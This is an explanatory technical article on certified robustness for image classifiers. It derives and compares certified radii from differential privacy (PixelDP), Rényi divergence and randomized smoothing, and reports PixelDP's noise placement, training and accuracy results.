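# Robustness certificates from differential privacy and Rényi divergence, and why they were looser than the tight Gaussian bound

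## What problem were these certificates meant to solve?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no small change to a given input can alter a classifier's answer. Researchers wanted such proofs because even when a neural network does very well on ordinary photographs, an attacker can usually make it return a wrong label with a change too slight for a person to notice. The first proofs covered only small networks. Between February 2018 and February 2019, three research groups produced certificates for much larger ones. All three methods add random noise to the input many times and use the network's average answer.

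The groups used different mathematics to turn that average into a guarantee. One used differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics without exposing the people behind them. Another used Rényi divergence, a quantity from information theory, and the last used hypothesis testing. From the same measurements, the differential privacy method proves a small safe distance around the input, the Rényi method proves a larger one, and hypothesis testing proves the largest that the measurements allow.

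### Adversarial examples and their size

An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a classic case in which an attacker puts a small sticker on a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to mistake it for a yield sign.

To prove anything about "small" changes one needs a number for their size. A digital image is a long list of pixel values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives the change, $v$. The L1 norm of $v$ adds up the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single entry. The three can disagree a good deal about the same change:

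| Change (pixel values on the 0–255 scale) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value by 255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 values by 25 each | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 values by 8 each | 31.4 | 0.99 | 0.031 |

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use the three changes in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to show how large an L2 distance of 1 is. The comparison between the three certificates uses L2 distance because that norm goes naturally with Gaussian noise. Some attacks don't fit any norm bound, and these certificates don't cover them.

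### Defences and certificates

Before 2018, most defences against adversarial examples were best-effort. Their designers trained a network in a new way, ran the known attacks against it, and reported that the attacks mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner broke one such defence, called distillation, soon after it appeared. Other researchers argued that a moving camera would spoil adversarial examples in the real world, but someone then built examples that survive rotation and scaling. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not find an adversarial example.

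A certificate guarantees that the classifier returns the same label at $x + v$ as at $x$ for all $v$ of norm at most $r$. This covers every attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A wrong label can also be certified, because the guarantee is only that the label stays the same. Most certification methods are conservative. They either prove that no adversarial example exists within $r$ or produce no certificate, and they sometimes produce no certificate even when no adversarial example exists.

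In early 2018 none of these methods worked at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Inception-v3, a standard network for ImageNet, takes about 268,000 numbers as input (299 by 299 pixels in three colours). Exact methods hand the whole network to a general-purpose solver, and even by 2019 nobody had taken them past networks with roughly 100,000 internal activations. Conservative methods tended to depend on the details of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) notes that one method could not handle more than one hidden layer, and another applied only to plain feedforward networks with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers by zero). One can also multiply together bounds on how fast each layer's output can change, but the result gets looser with every layer. All these methods have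 to reason about the inside of the network, which is very complicated when the network is large.

### The smoothed classifier

The noise-based approach avoids the difficulty by certifying a different classifier. Start with any ordinary classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + z) = c], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

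The notation on the right means that each pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues' system, averages the network's scores for each label instead of counting its votes. A couple of earlier defences used noise in a similar way, but without a proof. The most likely label under noise has probability $p_A$, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. If $p_A$ is far above $p_B$, a small shift of the image should not reverse their order, because the noisy copies of the shifted image largely overlap with those of the original.

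The certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that $g$'s label does not change. It depends on the proof as well as the classifier. Two correct proofs can start from the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ and certify different radii, and the true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be larger than either.

The method treats the base classifier $f$ as a black box, running it on noisy copies of the input and counting the labels. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can even be random. The approach therefore scales to large networks, since a network with ten times as many layers takes longer to run but is no harder to analyze. Treating $f$ as a black box also limits what anyone can prove, because a certificate that uses only $p_A$, $p_B$ and $\sigma$ has to hold for the most fragile base classifier that would produce those values, even if the actual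 network is more robust.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on a cautious lower bound estimated by sampling, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph, and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius certified for a given $p_A$, but it also hides more of the image's content and so lowers $p_A$.

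Researchers score a classifier on a test set by its certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labeled 67% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

### Differential privacy

The first of the three proofs came from differential privacy, a field with no obvious connection to robustness. A hospital might try to protect its patients' privacy by answering statistical questions about them but refusing questions about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) shows how easily this fails. If someone asks how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X carry it, the difference between the two answers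 reveals whether Mr X carries it.

Differential privacy prevents this by making the answers random. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record, such as the hospital's database with and without Mr X. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

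When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the output looks nearly the same whether or not Mr X is in the data. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.00001$, and the hospital would report a count above 130 with probability 10% without his record. With his record, that probability is at most about 16.5%. The inequality also holds with the databases swapped. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

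How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of the question, which is the most the true answer can change per unit change in the input. For a database, the unit is one person, so a count has sensitivity 1. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of the average age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100, which one person can shift by at most 0.01 years. When the answer is a list of numbers, its sensitivity depends on the norm used to measure the change, which is L2 for Gaussian noise.

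The Gaussian mechanism adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this sensitivity. If $\Delta$ is the L2 sensitivity, the classical formula achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the hospital's count, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this gives $\sigma \approx 9.7$, so a true count of 120 will usually come out between 100 and 140. The formula's guarantee covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1, and Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the formula adds more noise than the guarantee needs. In their experiments, exact calibration removed at least a third of the variance. Attaching a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ to Gaussian noise is also somewhat artificial, because for a fixed $\sigma$ the mechanism satisfies a whole curve of such pairs,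 with a smaller $\delta$ requiring a larger $\varepsilon$.

The privacy guarantee also holds after post-processing. Once the hospital has released a noisy count, anyone can round it, set negative values to zero or feed it into another program, and the same guarantee applies to the result, provided that nobody consults the original records again. This is because each set $S$ of final results corresponds to the set of noisy counts that lead to it, and the inequality already holds for that set.

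The definition of differential privacy applies to any kind of input, not only databases of people, once we decide which inputs count as neighbours. Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to images, treating two images as neighbours if they lie a short distance apart.

### Rényi divergence

The inequality above compares two probability distributions, one for each database, by looking at every possible set of outputs. Rényi divergence condenses the comparison into a single number. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over finitely many outcomes, and an order $\alpha$ that is positive and not equal to 1, van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define it as

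$$D_\alpha(P \| Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} q_i^{1-\alpha}.$$

Let $P$ be a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time and $Q$ a fair one. At order 2 the sum is $0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 1.64$, and the divergence is $\ln 1.64 \approx 0.49$. Two identical coins would give zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ raises the divergence to about 1.02, because the fair coin often lands tails and the biased one rarely does.

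Raising $\alpha$ puts more weight on the outcomes where $P$ exceeds $Q$ by the largest factor. For the biased coin against the fair one, the divergence rises from 0.37 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to 0.59 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where it depends only on the largest ratio, $0.9/0.5$. Differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ means exactly that the divergence of infinite order is at most $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise can't satisfy this condition, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussians grows without bound in the tails. In *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017), Mironov proposed bounding the divergence at a finite order instead, which Gaussian noise can satisfy.

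The data-processing inequality is the fact that applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the divergence between them. If we toss each coin twice, the order-2 divergence between the two pairs of tosses is about 0.99, double the earlier figure. If we record only the number of heads, the divergence stays at 0.99, because the order of the tosses carried no information about which coin we had. If we record only whether the two tosses matched, which happens 82% of the time with the biased coin and 50% with the fair one, the divergence falls to 0.34. A classifier is also a function, from noisy images to labels, so the divergence between the labels for two nearby images can't exceed the divergence between the noisy images, and may well be much smaller.

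### Three results in a year, and a running example

Lecuyer and colleagues posted their PixelDP paper in February 2018, with a certificate derived from the Gaussian mechanism and post-processing. In September 2018 Li and colleagues replaced the privacy inequality with Rényi divergence and obtained larger radii for the same kind of classifier. Cohen and colleagues followed in February 2019 with a proof in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem on the best test between two known distributions. They also showed that no argument from the same information can certify a larger radius, and gave the technique its current name, randomized smoothing.

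We can compare all three certificates on one example. Suppose there are only two labels, and under noise the base classifier returns label A with probability $p_A = 0.99$ and label B with probability $p_B = 0.01$. We ignore sampling error in these probabilities. All three certified radii are proportional to $\sigma$, so we measure them in units of $\sigma$. For example, a radius of $2\sigma$ is a distance of 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.25, and of 2 when $\sigma$ is 1.

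## How does a privacy guarantee become a robustness certificate?

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a random output can change when the input changes slightly. A robustness certificate has to show that the most likely label stays the same under such a change. Lecuyer and colleagues connected the two by defining which images count as neighbours, then using the privacy inequality to bound how much probability the most likely label can lose and the other labels can gain. The argument is short and uses little beyond the definition of differential privacy.

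### Pixels as records

In PixelDP the "database" is the single image being classified, not the training data, and its records are the pixel values. Under the usual neighbour relation, two images would be neighbours if they differed in one pixel value, by any amount. (Fioretto and colleagues distinguish adding or removing a record from exchanging it for another. Only exchange makes sense for an image, because its number of pixels is fixed.) This relation suits attacks that change a limited number of pixels drastically, like the sticker on the stop sign.

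An attack that people can't see usually changes many pixels slightly. To cover such attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues used a version of differential privacy that works with any measure of distance between inputs. The neighbours of $x$ are then all the images within distance $L$ of it in the chosen norm, including every image an attacker can produce by changing $x$ by at most $L$.

The noise comes in through the Gaussian mechanism, with the image itself as the answer to publish. If the image moves by $L$, the answer also moves by $L$, so the classical formula gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy for these neighbours when

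$$\sigma = \frac{L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon \le 1.$$

PixelDP can also add the noise after an early layer of the network. $L$ is then multiplied by the sensitivity of the computation before the noise.

For a fixed $\sigma$ and $\delta$, doubling the size of the attack doubles $\varepsilon$. (Lecuyer and colleagues write that it halves $\varepsilon$, but the formula beside that sentence is right.) Privacy researchers call this group privacy. For $\delta = 0$, Fioretto and colleagues prove it by changing a database one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

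The base classifier receives only the noisy image, so its output satisfies the same guarantee by the post-processing property. This holds even if the classifier uses randomness of its own, because a random classifier is a mixture of deterministic ones and the inequality still holds after averaging over them.

### Why the average can't move far

The outputs of a private procedure are random, so a single output at $x$ can still differ greatly from one at a neighbour $x'$. The smoothed classifier, however, uses only averages. If it counts votes, the privacy inequality applies directly to the probability of each label. When $S$ contains only the label A, the probability of A at $x$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability at $x'$, plus $\delta$.

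PixelDP averages scores, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Lecuyer and colleagues needed a slightly more general fact. They describe it as rather obvious, though nobody had stated it before. Suppose a random function $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private and its output always lies between 0 and $b$. Their Lemma 1 states that for all neighbours $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[M(x)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[M(x')] + b\delta.$$

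The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative random quantity equals the integral, over $t \geq 0$, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. For example, if a score is 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability, it exceeds $t$ with probability 1 for $t$ below 0.3, probability 1/2 for $t$ between 0.3 and 0.8, and probability 0 for $t$ above 0.8. The integral is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, which is the average of the two scores.

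For each $t$, "the output exceeds $t$" describes a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it. Integrating that inequality from 0 to $b$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M(x)] = \int_0^b \Pr[M(x) > t]\,dt \le \int_0^b \left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x') > t] + \delta\right)dt = e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[M(x')] + b\delta.$$

The term $b\delta$ appears because the proof integrates $\delta$ over an interval of thresholds of length $b$. For scores and votes $b = 1$, so the term is just $\delta$.

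The lower limit of 0 is necessary because the lemma can fail when outputs are negative. For example, a function that always returns $-1$ is perfectly private, since its output ignores the input, but the lemma would require $-1 \le -e^{\varepsilon}$, which is false for every positive $\varepsilon$. An earlier version of the PixelDP paper incorrectly stated the lemma for outputs that can be negative. In the corrected version, Lecuyer and colleagues split the output into its positive and negative parts and bound each separately. The error didn't affect their classification results, but the correction matters for certifying a network that predicts a quantity instead of a label.

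### The two factors of $e^{\varepsilon}$

Write $p_A'$ and $p_B'$ for the probabilities (or average scores) at a neighbour $x'$ of the two labels that come first and second at $x$. The lemma works in both directions, because $x$ is also a neighbour of $x'$. One direction limits how far the winner can fall:

$$p_A \le e^{\varepsilon} p_A' + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_A' \ge \frac{p_A - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

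The other limits how far the runner-up can rise:

$$p_B' \le e^{\varepsilon} p_B + \delta.$$

A label that came third at $x$ might overtake B at $x'$, but this causes no trouble. Every other label started with a probability of at most $p_B$, so none can end up above $e^{\varepsilon} p_B + \delta$. The winner therefore keeps its place if its lowest possible probability exceeds that figure. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and moving $\delta$ across gives Proposition 1 of Lecuyer and colleagues, which certifies the label at every neighbour of $x$ if

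$$p_A > e^{2\varepsilon} p_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

The proof therefore uses one factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to bound the winner's fall and another to bound the rival's rise. Each bound also includes a $\delta$, and the rival's $\delta$ gains a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ when both sides of the inequality are multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$.

In their main experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the condition becomes $p_A > 7.39\, p_B + 0.186$. If there are only two labels, A must have a probability of just over 90% to pass, but if there are many labels and the runner-up has only 1%, about 26% is enough.

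### Why a positive $\delta$ leaves no chance of failure

People often describe $\delta$ as the probability that a privacy guarantee fails. Fioretto and colleagues call it a margin of error, and note that "private except with probability $\delta$" is close to the formal definition but not exactly equivalent. Someone who reads $\delta$ as a failure probability might expect a certificate with $\delta = 0.05$ to be wrong 5% of the time.

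The $\delta$ term never makes the certificate wrong, because the certificate compares $p_A'$ with $p_B'$, which are fixed numbers once the classifier, the image and the noise level are fixed. By contrast, a hospital that publishes a noisy count publishes one random draw, and an unlucky draw can expose a real patient. In the certificate, bad noise draws can lower A's probability by at most $\delta$ beyond what the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ allows, and raise a rival's by at most an extra $\delta$. Proposition 1 already assumes the worst case for both.

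The certificate depends on chance only because $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimated by sampling, and more noise draws can make a false certificate as unlikely as desired. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can make a false certificate more likely only by submitting the same altered image many times or by controlling the random numbers.

This many draws would ruin a privacy guarantee. Each noisy answer released weakens the protection, and under the simplest rule the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100,000 noisy answers about the same record at $\varepsilon = 1$ each would leave no meaningful guarantee. The repetition is harmless for robustness, because the image doesn't need to stay secret and the guarantee applies to the average over the noise, which the draws only estimate.

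### From a yes-or-no test to a radius

Proposition 1 gives a yes-or-no test for one attack size $L$. For a fixed $\sigma$, the largest $L$ that passes is a certified radius. The proof can use any pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ that the noise satisfies, because the pair appears only in the proof and not in the classifier. Each valid pair gives a correct certificate, so we can take the largest radius over all of them.

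Cohen and colleagues worked this out in closed form. First solve the classical formula for $\delta$:

$$\delta = 1.25 \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

A larger attack makes the exponent less negative, and so makes $\delta$ larger. Substituting this into Proposition 1 and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_A - e^{2\varepsilon}p_B}{1.25\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon})} > \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

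The right-hand side is always positive, so the left-hand side has to be positive too, which requires $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(p_A/p_B)$. Taking logarithms, solving for $L$ and choosing the best $\varepsilon$ gives the PixelDP radius:

$$R = \sup_{0 < \varepsilon \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)} \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\left(\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{p_A - e^{2\varepsilon}p_B}\right)}}.$$

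Here "sup" means the largest value that the expression attains or approaches as $\varepsilon$ varies over the stated range. Increasing $\varepsilon$ raises the numerator, because a weaker privacy guarantee covers a larger attack for the same noise, but it also multiplies the runner-up's probability by $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which requires a smaller $\delta$.

In the running example, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. The second limit on $\varepsilon$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 99 \approx 2.30$, so the limit of 1 is the one that applies. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula gives a radius of $0.318\sigma$, and the radius keeps growing all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$. There the denominator inside the logarithm is $0.99 - 7.389 \times 0.01 = 0.916$, the numerator is $1.25 \times 3.718 = 4.648$, and

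$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln(4.648/0.916)}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.624}} \approx 0.555\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, this is an L2 distance of about 0.139, which covers a change of 35 (on the 0–255 scale) to one pixel value, or of 3.5 to each of 100 pixel values.

The corresponding $\delta$ is about 0.246, which is far too large for privacy. A hospital could publish its entire database with probability 0.246, publish nothing otherwise, and still satisfy the definition with that $\delta$. Fioretto and colleagues recommend values far below one divided by the number of people in the data. Such a large $\delta$ is acceptable for robustness, because the certificate only requires that A remain more probable than any other class.

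At a distance of $0.555\sigma$, where the certificate reaches its limit, these values in the two inequalities allow A's probability to fall as low as 0.274 and B's to rise as high as 0.274. With only two labels, both can't happen at once, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The proof of Proposition 1 doesn't use that fact, so the certificate is limited by a combination that is impossible here.

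### A ceiling near $0.57\sigma$

One would hope for a much larger radius when the classifier is more confident. The formula gives very little more:

| $p_A$ (with $p_B = 1 - p_A$) | Best $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.04 | $0.181\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.07 | $0.390\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.25 | $0.555\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.27 | $0.569\sigma$ |
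| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | $0.570\sigma$ |

The last row is a ceiling for every input and every classifier. Since $p_A$ is at most 1 and $p_B$ is at least 0, the denominator inside the logarithm can't exceed 1, so

$$R \le \sup_{0 < \varepsilon \le 1} \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\left(1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\right)}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln\left(1.25\,(1+e)\right)}} \approx 0.5705\sigma.$$

The expression increases with $\varepsilon$ throughout this range, which is why the largest value is at $\varepsilon = 1$.

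This ceiling comes from the proof, not the classifier. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so a base classifier that returns A with probability 1 under noise must return A almost everywhere. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input, so its true radius is infinite, but this argument certifies only $0.57\sigma$.

Because of this ceiling, certifying a radius of 0.5 with the PixelDP formula requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.88, whatever the network. Cohen and colleagues certified that radius for almost half of their ImageNet sample with $\sigma = 0.25$. At that noise level, the PixelDP formula cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.143.

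The classical formula has no guarantee above $\varepsilon = 1$, so the limit $\varepsilon \le 1$ can't simply be dropped. (Balle and Wang state the theorem for $\varepsilon$ strictly below 1, which gives the same radius because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily close to 1.) They also proved that the formula fails when $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Its noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, but for large $\varepsilon$ any Gaussian noise that gives the privacy guarantee must have a standard deviation of at least $\Delta/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which shrinks more slowly. At $\delta = 0.25$ the two curves cross at $\varepsilon \approx 6.4$, so the formula is false beyond that point. Using $\varepsilon > 1$ safely requires Balle and Wang's exact calibration.

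### Laplace noise and L1 attacks

The ceiling applies only to the classical Gaussian formula. Lecuyer and colleagues also gave a certificate for attacks measured in the L1 norm. It uses Laplace noise, which has no $\delta$ and no upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ has a density proportional to $e^{-|z|/\lambda}$ for each pixel value. If the image moves by $v$, the density of any particular noisy image changes by a factor of at most $e^{\|v\|_1/\lambda}$, because by the triangle inequality no noisy image can become closer or further in L1 distance by more than $\|v\|_1$. For attacks of L1 size at most $L$, the mechanism therefore satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = L/\lambda$ and $\delta = 0$. Proposition 1 reduces to $p_A > e^{2L/\lambda}p_B$, and solving for $L$ gives

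$$R_1 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

Lecuyer and colleagues write $\sigma$ for the noise level throughout, but in one place it is the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, and in another it is the scale $\lambda$. Using the standard deviation in place of the scale would overstate the radius by 41%.

For $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln 99 \approx 2.30\lambda$, or 1.62 standard deviations of the noise. The Gaussian certificate of 0.555 standard deviations also covers L1 attacks of that size, since the L2 norm of a change never exceeds its L1 norm. So for the same $p_A$, $p_B$ and standard deviation, Laplace noise certifies almost three times the L1 distance. The Laplace radius also grows without limit as $p_B$ approaches zero.

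Even so, this is not the largest radius that Laplace noise allows. Teng and colleagues proved a tight bound in 2019, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives it again by a different method. For $p_A$ above one half, it is

$$\lambda \ln\frac{1}{2(1 - p_A)},$$

which comes to $3.91\lambda$ in the example. The two radii nearly agree when $p_A$ is only slightly above one half and there are two labels, but as $p_A$ approaches 1 the PixelDP radius falls towards half of the tight one.

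The privacy inequality can also give the tight bound, so it does not cause this gap. The labels other than A have total probability $1 - p_A$ at $x$, so applying the inequality to them as a group shows that their total at $x'$ is at most $e^{L/\lambda}(1 - p_A)$. If this upper bound is below one half, A still has a majority and wins. Solving for $L$ gives exactly the tight bound, with one factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead of two.

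Proposition 1 has an advantage when there are many labels and none has a majority. If label A has 40% and no other label has more than 10%, the majority argument certifies no radius, while the PixelDP formula still certifies an L1 radius of $0.69\lambda$.

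## How did PixelDP work in a real network, and what did it certify?

A PixelDP network is an ordinary neural network with an extra layer that adds random noise to its input. The proof gives the amount of noise required for a given attack size, but not where to add the noise or how to train the network with it. Lecuyer and colleagues worked out both, then tested the system on five image datasets.

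### Where to put the noise

The noise has to grow in proportion to the sensitivity of the layers before it. The simplest option is to add the noise to the image itself, where the sensitivity is 1 because no layers come before the noise.

The second option is to add the noise after the first layer. In most image networks this layer is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, and its sensitivity is a norm of the weight matrix. For example, a layer that turns two pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the outputs $3x_1$ and $4x_1 + 5x_2$ has a matrix with columns $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 5)$. In an L1 attack, the attacker changes the output most by putting the whole change on one pixel value, so the sensitivity is the largest column norm. This is 7 if we measure the output in L1 (for Laplace noise) and 5 if we measure it in L2 (for Gaussian noise). In an L2 attack, the attacker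 can gain by changing both values at once, and the sensitivity is the matrix's largest singular value, about 6.7.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. It is also linear, so one can write it as a large matrix with many repeated entries and use the same norms.

The third option is to add the noise deeper in the network. The sensitivity of two consecutive layers is at most the product of their sensitivities, and a ReLU has a sensitivity of 1, so it does not increase the product. But the product overstates the true sensitivity more as layers are added, and Lecuyer and colleagues saw no good way to bound the sensitivity of some common layers, such as batch normalisation. They therefore recommended adding the noise early. Other researchers have since designed networks in which every layer has a sensitivity of at most 1. These networks need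 no noise, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one such network to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

The last option is to put the noise in a separate network in front of the classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues used an auto-encoder, which is a network trained to reproduce its input and is often used to remove noise from images. They trained a small one with a noise layer after its first convolution, and passed its output to an existing Inception-v3 network. They then trained Inception for another 20,000 steps while keeping the auto-encoder fixed. This way, they did not have to train an ImageNet classifier from scratch.

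All four options rely on post-processing to extend the guarantee from the noise layer to the final label, which works only if the later layers receive no noise-free information about the image. Many modern networks contain skip connections, which copy values from one layer directly to a later one. If a skip connection started before the noise and ended after it, the later layers would receive a clean copy of the features and the proof would fail. Skip connections that start after the noise don't affect the guarantee, so PixelDP could use residual networks, which contain many skip connections.

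### Keeping the sensitivity fixed in training

The proof needs noise only when the network makes predictions, but a network trained without noise predicts poorly when it is added. Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they trained without noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' method also drops sharply without noise in training.

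Training with noise inside the network creates a new difficulty. Suppose the first layer's weights grow by a factor of 100 and the next layer's weights shrink by the same factor. The network computes the same function as before, but noise of a fixed size between the two layers now hardly matters. This makes the training images easier to classify, so ordinary training pushes the weights in this direction. It also multiplies the sensitivity by 100 and divides the certified radius by 100. (Noise in the image itself avoids the problem, because training can't rescale the pixels.)

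PixelDP prevents this by holding the sensitivity of the early layers at 1. Against L1 attacks, it rescales the columns of the weight matrix so that none has a norm above 1. Against L2 attacks, it uses a correction from the earlier Parseval networks method to push all the singular values towards 1 after each training step. The layers after the noise need no constraint.

The Parseval correction is only approximate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact correction after every update would take too much computation, so training runs only a few correction steps, which don't strictly enforce the limit on sensitivity. If the largest singular value ended up at 1.05, a certificate calculated with a value of 1 would overstate the radius by 5%. Computing the largest singular value after training and using it in the formula avoids this error.

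The residual networks originally standardised each image by its own brightness and contrast, which magnifies small changes more in low-contrast images than in high-contrast ones. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this step because it made the sensitivity depend on the input. To their surprise, the undefended networks became more accurate without it.

### From noisy runs to a certificate

To classify an image, PixelDP runs the network $n$ times with fresh noise and averages the scores for each label. The certificate needs the true averages, so PixelDP puts an interval around each estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, gives

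$$\text{true average} = \text{estimate} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2k}{1-\eta}}$$

for all $k$ labels at once, with probability at least $\eta$. The factor $2k$ comes from a union bound. Each of the $k$ intervals can fail in two directions, so the formula divides the permitted failure probability $1 - \eta$ equally among $2k$ possible failures.

PixelDP then applies the condition from Proposition 1, replacing $p_A$ with the lower end of the winning label's interval and $p_B$ with the highest upper end among the other labels' intervals. The certificate is correct whenever the intervals contain the true values, so it fails with probability at most $1 - \eta$.

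A wider confidence interval reduces the certified radius. With 10 labels, 300 runs and 95% confidence, the interval is about ±0.10. Even if every run gives label A a score of 1, the certificate can use only $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, which gives a radius of $0.39\sigma$ instead of the $0.57\sigma$ that exact averages would allow.

Counting votes instead of averaging scores gives a larger radius, because each vote is either 0 or 1 and the Clopper–Pearson interval is exact for such counts. For 300 unanimous votes, it gives $p_A \ge 0.98$ and $p_B \le 0.02$ at the same confidence, which raises the radius to $0.54\sigma$. Lecuyer and colleagues found higher certified accuracy with votes, but the networks that used votes did slightly worse against actual attacks, and the main experiments used scores.

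### Accuracy with and without a certificate

The five datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For each dataset, Lecuyer and colleagues built up to four networks for L2 attacks of different sizes $L$, always with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With a sensitivity of 1, these settings require $\sigma \approx 2.54L$, so $\sigma$ ranged from about 0.08 to 2.5.

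The noise lowered ordinary accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly:

| Attack size $L$ | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
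| 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

(The text of the PixelDP paper gives 37.7% accuracy for CIFAR-10 at $L = 1.0$, but that is the ImageNet figure.) At $L = 0.1$, accuracy fell moderately on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where it fell by 16 percentage points. At $L = 1.0$, the MNIST network was little more accurate than random guessing among ten digits.

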